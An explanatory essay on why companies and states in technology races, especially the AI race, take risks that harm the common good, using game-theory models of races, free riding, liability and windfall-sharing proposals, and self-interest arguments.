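# Why self-interest and cognitive bias lead people in technology races to choose against the common good

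## What there is to explain

A technology race is a contest to build a technology first, in which competitors can move faster by taking less care. Fear of a German atomic bomb set off one such race during the Second World War, and companies and states are now in another to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). People in these races often say that they want what is best for humanity. Some also say that racing makes the technology more dangerous, but keep racing. Scholars who have tried to explain this disagree on many points, including whether the racers are doing anything wrong.

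AI is the best-documented case because the people racing to build it have put their view of the danger in writing. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories in May 2023 included Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories and noted that the industry leaders among them were building the technology they were warning about.

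All three companies went on building. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) listed an automated AI researcher, a system that would itself do AI research, as part of the first of the company's three main goals. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and also asked for limits on how far such systems may outstrip people. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

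Leaders could sign the 2023 sentence and keep building without contradiction, because it asked for mitigation, not a halt. The tension arises because the same leaders also say they believe that competition adds to the danger. Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and conceded that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not accept excessive risks just to stay ahead of competitors, according to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Two months later his company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories kept comparable standards, in a passage that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) highlighted. Anyone who believes that competition adds to the danger and races anyway is, by their own account, adding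 to it, unless something outweighs that effect.

There would be no puzzle if the warnings were insincere. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. This may be partly true, but it does not fit the history very well. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If talk of extinction were mainly good advertising, Meta's leaders would have had much the same reason to join in, yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that they had not signed the statement. Neither fact shows what anybody privately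 believes, and a warning can be both sincere and useful to the person who gives it.

### Terms

A *racer* is any person, company or state that takes part in a technology race. For example, a chemist who hurries to patent a compound before a competitor is a racer, and so is the firm that employs her. *Bystanders* are people who are affected by the race but take no part in it.

The *collectively best outcome* is the outcome with the highest expected welfare, summed over everyone affected, bystanders included. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people counts as a thousand deaths. If a year's delay costs two drug companies 50 million dollars and spares their patients injuries worth 500 million, the delay is collectively better, however much the companies dislike it. (Philosophers dispute who belongs in the sum, above all whether people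 not yet born do.)

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that an act brings to people other than the one who acts, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Racers impose externalities on one another as well as on bystanders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any mental task that people can do. In a catastrophe, each player would lose an amount D. Even a player who counts his own loss in full ignores his rival's, so he weighs a loss of D instead of their joint loss of 2D and deploys the technology too early. If the catastrophe also harmed a few billion bystanders, each racer would bear only a very small fraction of the total loss.

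The other terms concern a racer's motives and judgement, and can be illustrated by an engineer who has to approve a rocket launch. *Self-interest* is a person's concern for their own money, career, status, power and survival. A self-interested engineer knows that the crew is in danger but approves the launch because she would lose a promotion if she refused. *Motivated reasoning* is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, while believing oneself impartial. In this case, the engineer's desire for the promotion affects how she reads the test results, and she sincerely concludes that the seals will hold. An *unmotivated bias* is a systematic error of judgement that does not depend on what the person wants. Here the engineer has no personal stake in the launch but still underestimates the risk, because she recalls twenty successful flights more easily than the near misses.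 She approves the launch in all three cases, so an observer cannot tell from the approval alone which of the three led to it.

### Three games for two racers

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a simple game, two racers each choose to go fast or be careful without knowing the other's choice. The table shows their payoffs, where higher numbers are better. When one racer goes fast and the other is careful, the fast racer's payoff is listed first.

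| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| One fast, one careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In a race version of the game, a racer whose rival is careful gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the racer gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better in both cases, so both racers do it and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it. Talking it over does not help much by itself. The World Politics article *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* notes in a footnote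 that promises in this game are unreliable, and that a player who feels morally bound to keep them has different payoffs and so is playing a different game.

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, care is the best reply to care (4 against 3) and speed is the best reply to speed (2 against 1), so each racer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability one racer assigns to the other being careful. The expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, for care and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for speed. Care has the higher expected payoff only if p is above one half. Two racers who both strongly prefer mutual care will therefore both go fast if each thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

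In Deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each racer does better by choosing speed over care, getting 4 instead of 2 against a careful rival and 3 instead of 1 against a fast one. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both racers also prefer the result, since each gets 3 when both choose speed and would get 2 if both took care. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) treats payoffs as one of three conditions for cooperation between states that have no government above them. A summary of the article, *'Cooperation under Anarchy' by Oye, 1985*, quotes Oye's diagnosis of deadlock as "absence of mutual interest".

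The payoffs so far cover only the racers. Suppose that bystanders lose 10 points whenever one or both racers go fast, and that a point is worth the same to everyone. If both racers are careful, the total for racers and bystanders together is 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, 8 in the assurance game and 4 in deadlock. If both go fast, the totals are −6, −6 and −4. If only one goes fast, the total is −5 or −6. In every game, the best outcome for the group as a whole is for both racers to be careful.

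The games differ in whether the racers have any reason to agree to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, such an agreement would make both racers better off and save the bystanders their 10 as well. In the assurance game, each racer only has to believe that the other will keep the agreement, while in the prisoner's dilemma there must be a penalty for breaking it. In deadlock, the racers have no motive to sign an agreement because each would lose a point, so somebody else has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 for going fast would be enough, because speed would then bring less than 2 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a fast one. Bystanders could also pay the racers a little over 1 each to commit to being careful. That is much less than the 10 they would otherwise lose, but there are many bystanders, and each would rather let the others pay.

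### Which game the racers are in

Adding one loss to the payoffs can turn deadlock into either of the other two games. Suppose each racer in a deadlock counts a loss of c whenever anyone goes fast, either because the catastrophe would hit the racers too or because they care what happens to other people. Two careful racers still get 2 each. A lone fast racer now gets 4 − c, two fast racers get 3 − c each, and a lone careful racer gets 1 − c. While c is below 1, the game remains a deadlock. Between 1 and 2, it is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 1.5, for example, two fast racers get 1.5 each, less than the 2 they would each get if both were careful. Above 2, it becomes an assurance game, because a racer whose rival is careful does better by being careful too.

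Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 work Tan summarises, found the last of these changes in a model of the AGI race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment (an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. This implies that a big enough danger restrains the racers, but Tan argues that it may do so before a race begins and fails to once the race is under way. The numbers above show why. Against a rival who is already going fast, speed brings 3 − c and care brings 1 − c, so speed is better by 2 whatever the size of the catastrophe. A racer who felt the bystanders' loss as his own, and subtracted the full 10, would be careful beside a careful rival but would still go fast beside a fast one.

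This result depends heavily on the assumption that one fast racer does as much harm as two. Suppose that the second fast racer adds a further loss of x, which the racer also counts. Speed against a fast rival now brings 3 − c − x, and care is the better reply when x is above 2. Such a loss could arise because two careless laboratories have more chances of an accident than one, and each gives the other a reason to hurry. The *replacement excuse*, the thought that one may do a harmful thing because someone else would do it anyway, therefore depends on x being small.

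The value of c also depends on belief, since an expected loss is a probability times a size. Someone who thinks extinction next to impossible will look at the AI race and see a deadlock, with nothing in it to regret. Someone who signed the 2023 statement in earnest ought to see a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and ought to want limits that bind everyone. The companies' recent requests fit this rather well. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", Ya Libnan quotes Amodei as writing. (It fits Sacks's suspicion too, which is a nuisance for anyone who hopes to read motives off proposals.)

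Real races are more complicated than these games. They have more than two racers, who differ in strength, make new choices every few months and can take more or less care. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models even of the conflicts between governments that scholars had used them to explain. The games are most useful for making a claim precise. If someone says that incentives explain a race, we can check whether its payoffs resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma, or those of a stag hunt between racers who do not trust each other.

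### Five explanations

Why, then, do people who profess concern for everyone go fast?

1. Race incentives are enough: racers would accept care on all sides, but going fast is the best reply to rivals whom they cannot trust or bind.
2. Racers act from self-interest, in that they know roughly what they are risking on other people's behalf and give it little weight beside their own money, status and power.
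3. Through motivated reasoning, people who want to build the technology come to believe, quite sincerely, that it is safe enough or that it is safest in their hands.
4. Racers make honest errors about the risk, with no wish behind them, and selection does the rest, because those who happen to underestimate the danger join the race while those who see it clearly stay out.
5. Racers sincerely believe that racing is right, for instance because a careful developer in front leaves the world safer than a careless one, and they may be correct.

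All of these can be true of different people in one company, or of one person at different times. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) notes that Amodei published his November essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. People who work there face rivals, and many have wealth at stake. They also have an argument that their work makes the world safer, and they have reason to find it convincing whether or not it is sound. People who thought the enterprise too dangerous mostly did not apply to work there.

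## The view that race incentives are enough

On this view, people who see the danger clearly, make no mistakes in reasoning, and are no more selfish than most people will still race because of the incentives they face. Each would accept a slower race if everyone slowed down, but expects that if they slowed down alone, a rival would take the lead and the danger would be almost as great as before.

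Two AI company leaders have described their position in nearly these terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange to study when competing firms will stop. Amodei later judged a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, which fits the view less well.

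The same reasoning is common outside the companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, describes students who hear the case that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and ask why people are still building it. The usual answer, according to the essay, is that AGI is an arms race. As an example, the author quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". (The author disputes at least the usual label for the race, as the title shows.)

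Economists can check whether incentives alone could produce such a race by modeling racers who calculate perfectly. If these racers still take risks that leave all of them worse off, a race does not require error. The model cannot show that real racers make no errors, and most of the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

### Free riders

Mancur Olson, an American economist, made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to advance it. Suppose a precaution costs the person who takes it $10 and brings the group $100 in benefits, shared equally. In a group of five, each member's share is $20, so any member would gain by paying for the precaution alone. In a group of fifty, each share is $2, so nobody pays, although the group as a whole would gain $90. Every member would rather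 *free ride*, which means enjoying the benefit while someone else pays. Olson concluded that large groups seldom act together unless they can offer *selective incentives*, such as insurance that a trade union provides only to its members.

He also argued that a small group with a lot at stake tends to defeat a large group whose members each have little at stake. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann illustrates this with American quotas on sugar imports, which created 2,261 jobs and reduced overall welfare by 1.162 billion dollars, or more than 500,000 dollars a job. Sugar producers gained enough from the quotas to lobby for them, while consumers lost a few dollars each and had little reason to organise.

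In a technology race, too, a few companies and states stand to win the prize, while the risk falls on everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew poll of February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. (An AI agent found the figure for the author.) That majority has not stopped the race, which is roughly what Olson would have expected. But his rule has exceptions. Gunnar Trumbull, another critic, points out that retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation despite being numerous and scattered.

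Olson's argument explains why bystanders are weak better than it explains how the racers behave. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, and small groups should find it easiest to organise. The AI companies struggle to do so because a careful company bears the burden of providing a benefit its rivals share and also gives those rivals a better chance of winning. Capturing this second effect requires a model in which companies compete to win.

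### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because the losers never finish.

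The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to ten, so skimping will rarely change the result. If µ is 0.1, the most capable team loses to the least capable whenever its safety level is more than 0.1 higher.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is *enmity*, which is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a payoff of 0 for every team implies that the disaster harms them all equally.

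Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. We can find it by asking what happens if one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The winner's AI works with probability s whoever wins, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ.
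- The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases. In those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ = 1 and enmity is 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity among the five teams falls to 0.2, then en = 1 and the risk disappears.

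More teams make the race more dangerous. A team's gain from a small cut in safety, εse/µ, is the same however many teams compete, but its expected loss falls as teams are added, because a team that wins less often suffers less often from its own carelessness.

The teams gain nothing from this risk. Two teams with enmity 1 each win half the time, whether both are completely safe or both choose s = 1/2. Each team's expected payoff would be 1/2 with complete safety, but is 1/4 in the race. For five teams, the payoff falls from 1/5 to 1/25. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose how careful to be, rather than just choosing between care and speed.

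### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Suppose that abler teams still end up with higher scores, so that the ablest team wins. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. By reducing its safety a little, it can overtake rivals who are slightly abler than itself. The number it overtakes depends on how closely scores are bunched together. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and a lower rate means closer bunching. The same comparison of gain and cost as before gives

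s(x) × e(n − 1) = x × (1 − s′(x)).

If safety is proportional to capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team therefore takes fewer precautions than a strong one, because it has little other hope of winning.

The overall risk is the average of 1 − s(x) for the winning team. The winner is the ablest of n teams, and the average capability of the ablest is nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is below en − e + 1, so that no team reaches complete safety, the risk is

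1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 1, the winner has an average capability of 2/3 and takes precautions equal to half its capability, so average safety is 1/3. The risk is therefore 67 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety, s, depends on Δ, its margin in capability over the second team. To win, the second team must be less safe than the leader by at least Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader can't be safer than that without giving it one. The average margin between two teams at µ = 1 is 1/3, so with enmity 1 the risk is again 67 per cent.

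The table gives the risk of disaster at µ = 1 according to these formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| Five teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The reassuring result for five teams with little enmity depends on the teams not knowing where they stand. Once they know, a weak team can see that it needs to take risks, and a leader with a close rival can see that it cannot take much care and stay ahead. AI companies today publish test scores for each new model, so the right-hand columns probably describe them better than the left-hand one, although they also have internal models that their rivals cannot see.

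Adding teams usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do. Tan looks at the end of a race between two players, when each has to decide whether to deploy AGI or wait. He thinks that even the prospect of a huge catastrophe no longer restrains them at that point, because it would hit both players whoever caused it.

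In the May 2026 version of the model, V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the probability that it is safe and D is each player's loss if it is not. The player who deploys first is the leader. The other, the follower, receives a share S of the prize, which is close to zero if the winner takes all. Their expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

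The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

If I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and S = 0, each player will deploy rather than follow once V passes 10/0.8 = 12.5. The leader's expected payoff is positive only once V passes (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. At V = 25, for example, the leader expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the follower expects −20. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each a payoff of zero, but each deploys to avoid being the follower. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region".

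A worse catastrophe widens this region. If D rises to 1,000, the players still deploy once V reaches 12.5, but they do not benefit from deploying until V reaches 262.5. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten everyone but not to end the race, would not slow the players down by itself. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy does not strike either. Waiting has a payoff of about zero, so D appears only in the payoff from attacking. A more destructive war is therefore a stronger reason not to start one.

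The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that waiting could delay deployment long enough for safety research to raise π from 0.8 to 0.9. At V = 25 and D = 100, the expected loss would be 10 whether the player waited or deployed. At D = 1,000, it would be 100 from waiting and 190 from deploying, so a larger catastrophe would strongly favour waiting. Tan's result therefore applies to a player who is convinced that waiting will gain no time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint can be stable where firms can observe and respond to each other's moves, if the hazard is high enough.

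### Making the leader pay, or the follower rich

Tan compares the players with a planner who wants the best total result for both. The planner counts the loss from catastrophe once for each player and waits until V reaches (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan proposes two ways to make the players wait that long.

A regulator could impose a liability on whoever deploys an AGI that turns out to be misaligned. This cost falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 200, twice D, raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan calls this closing the suicide region, meaning nobody deploys before the planner would. At that threshold, the player who deploys and the follower both still expect to lose 20, so there is no advantage in deploying sooner.

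Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, and Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The deposit could be much smaller than the liability, because in Tan's equation a player pays the liability only if the AGI is misaligned, which has a one-in-five chance in the example. If a player was certain to lose the deposit, 40 would deter it as well as a liability of 200.

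The other proposal is to share the prize. Under a *windfall clause*, developers agree in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the follower receives 40 per cent of the prize in the example, the threshold for deploying is 10/(0.2 × 0.8) = 62.5, the same as the planner's. Both players break even at that prize, so neither has to deploy at an expected loss. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make either player hurry. Sharing the prize lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because a rival's success becomes less of a loss.

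Tan is less hopeful about monitoring unless something also reduces the prize for coming first. Players who can verify that their rivals are still far from AGI can take their time. But a player who learns that a rival is about to finish has a reason to rush out an unsafe system first.

### Why a racer may want to be stopped

The models so far have a fixed number of racers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens as more firms enter the market. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

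Dziuda explained why in a June article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In an example with invented numbers, AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe, which has a 60 per cent probability, takes 100 from every firm. The winner expects 40 − 60 = −20, and each of the others expects −60. Each firm would therefore rather win than let another firm win, but would most prefer that nobody reached AGI.

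Such a firm has a good reason to ask for regulation. Suppose there are five equal firms and a rule binding all of them would reduce the risk to 20 per cent. Each firm expects 0.2 × 40 − 60 = −52 without the rule and 0.2 × 80 − 20 = −4 with it. A firm that slowed down alone would give up some or all of its chance at the prize and might reduce the risk only slightly. A firm can therefore race at full speed while sincerely asking the government to slow everyone down.

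This explains much of the gap between what AI companies say and what they do. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies' calls for rules need not come from public-minded restraint, because common rules also relieve them of pressure from rivals. Such calls need not be the "regulatory capture" that David Sacks suspected either, since a rule can serve a company's interests by sparing it a race it does not want to run.

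Regulation is only one way to change the incentives. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on doom risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources can increase the risk instead.

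Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition affects the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If all three observe the same limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 per cent. Gan chooses the limit that maximises the companies' joint payoff, without counting effects on bystanders, so the companies race almost four times too fast even for their own collective good.

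However, Gan assumed the speed of the race rather than deriving it from his model. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until three companies would choose to go that fast. He then shows how much of that speed each incentive would have to account for.

At the speed companies choose when racing, one more month of delay would lower the *cumulative hazard*, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083. A single owner who discounted the future at 0.25 per cent a month, as Gan assumes, would keep slowing down until another month lowered the hazard by only 0.0025. Three companies that each counted a third of the hazard would stop slowing down at 0.0075, which is less than a tenth of 0.083. The rest of the gap has to come from each company's desire to reach the prize before the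 others.

Gan also asks how much safer the companies would be without the contest. Removing the contest before removing their neglect of one another's losses eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common limit. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, these figures are 69 and 44 per cent. The exact share is therefore rather uncertain, but in all these cases the wish to come first accounts for much of the added risk.

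For the same reason, Gan expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster.

### How much the racers have to want to win

Race incentives also depend on how much the teams care about who wins, which limits this view. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, gives complete safety at enmity 0, however many teams there are. Winning is worth se more than losing, so when e is 0, a team that cut its precautions would add to the risk and gain nothing it cared about.

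The same is true of Tan's players. If each valued the other's prize as much as its own, leading would have no advantage over following and would cost *I*, so neither would hurry to deploy first. Caring about bystanders helps too. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of society's losses into account.

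A race is therefore dangerous only if racers prefer their own victory, and if the disaster is extinction, that preference may have to be very strong. Enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from the disaster. A company that would lose 1 billion dollars if a rival won and would give up 100 billion to avoid the disaster has an enmity of 0.01. At µ = 1, if none of the companies knew its own capability, there would be no risk unless more than a hundred of them raced. If all capabilities were public, five such companies would run a risk of about 2.5 per cent, compared with 83 per cent at enmity 1. A 2.5 per cent risk of extinction is frightening, but it is far below the near-certain ruin that people often have in mind when they say that racers have no choice.

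There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. The risk then does not fall to zero as enmity shrinks. For two teams at µ = 1, it approaches one third. The teams hardly mind who wins, but each expects a weaker rival to take even fewer precautions, so it cuts its own to stay ahead. When enmity is exactly 0, the teams could also all choose complete safety and none would have a reason to change, so their problem resembles an assurance game.

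Apart from that case, incentives explain a dangerous race only if we assume that the racers care enough about winning. Holders of this view can fairly call it ordinary to prefer winning to losing, but it is less ordinary to want victory so much that a rival's safe success seems nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Someone might feel that way because they love money or power, or because they distrust what the rival would do with the technology, and e would be the same in either case.

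## The view that racers put their own gains above others' losses

On this view, racers know roughly what risks they are imposing on other people, and they go ahead because they would get the gains while others would bear most of the losses. They need not be malicious. A driver who is late for work may speed past a school without wishing the children any harm. Similarly, a person who hates the thought of human extinction may accept a small chance of it in return for a career, a fortune or a longer life.

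Selfish motives could also explain why racers care about winning as much as most of the race models require.

### A career against the future of humanity

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asks why anyone with normal values would use a system that might help to end humanity. She answers that most of the harm of extinction is an externality, meaning it falls on other people, so anyone who chooses for private gain will take more risk than is good for humanity as a whole.

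One of her examples is a client who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that such systems are gradually taking control of the world's resources away from people, and doesn't want this to happen. But one more customer hardly affects the outcome, and choosing the AI lawyer saves the client $9,900.

Another example is a developer who must either deploy the largest model so far or call off the project. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is big enough to threaten humanity's existence. She values the future of humanity highly, but less than ten times as much as her career, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk to that future matters less to her than a tenth of her career. Calling off the project would damage her career by more than that, so she deploys the model.

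The example can be turned into a rule. A person who weighs things this way will stop only if

chance of catastrophe × share of it that stopping prevents × value of humanity's future > value of the career.

If the chance is 1 per cent and stopping would remove all of it, the developer stops only if she values humanity's future more than 100 times as much as her career. If stopping would remove only a tenth of the risk, because rivals would soon deploy something similar, she has to value it more than 1,000 times as much.

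AI Impacts describes a world in which many people choose separately whether to use dangerous systems, and all of them expect the others to use enough to destroy humanity anyway. Even people who would have refused if the outcome depended on them alone then have a reason to go ahead.

Suppose a developer values humanity's future at ten careers and thinks that stopping would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. The left-hand side of the rule is then the chance of catastrophe times one career, so it can never exceed one career. He would carry on even if catastrophe were certain, as long as it came after he retired. If it would come at once and end his career too, he would stop if the chance of catastrophe were above 50 per cent.

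The result is very different when the calculation includes everyone. Suppose that each of eight billion people values humanity's future at only a thousandth of a career, for a total of eight million careers. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 8,000 careers and requires giving up one.

Grace gives several reasons to expect such choices to be common. The harm may come decades after the decision. People usually care much less about future strangers than about themselves today, and they rarely give away large parts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Many also say they do not value humanity's survival for its own sake.

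The rule probably overstates what most employees have at stake. An AI researcher who resigns can usually find other well-paid work, so the right-hand side should be the difference in value between the two careers. If she would lose a tenth of her career's value by leaving, and her leaving would entirely prevent a 1 per cent risk, she would stop if she valued the future at more than ten careers. But one researcher's resignation prevents very little. If it removed a ten-thousandth of the risk, she would have to value the future at more than 100,000 careers.

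The rule explains past conduct almost too easily. Nobody can observe how much a particular person values humanity's future, so any decision to carry on fits some value. Carrying on also doesn't show that someone is unusually selfish. A developer who would give up 99 careers to save humanity, if she had them, would still deploy the model with the 1 per cent risk.

### Living long enough to benefit

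So far, the racer gains a career and other people bear the risk. A racer who expects AI to cure ageing could also gain centuries of life, and might then accept a large risk of dying.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, weighs these gains and losses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths.

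Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

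The same formula applies to individuals. A person with 10 years left gains life expectancy from an immediate launch if the risk is below 99.3 per cent, and one with 60 years left gains if it is below 95.7 per cent. Their interests differ more when success adds fewer years. If it adds 20, the limits are 67 per cent for the person with 10 years left and 25 per cent for the one with 60.

Bostrom adds up the interests of everyone alive today, not just those of the racers. He thinks the poor and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. He takes the *person-affecting view*, that only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway count. He sets aside the *impersonal view*, that the lives of possible future people also count, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But a racer who cared only about his own survival could use the same arithmetic.

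### Waiting for a safer launch

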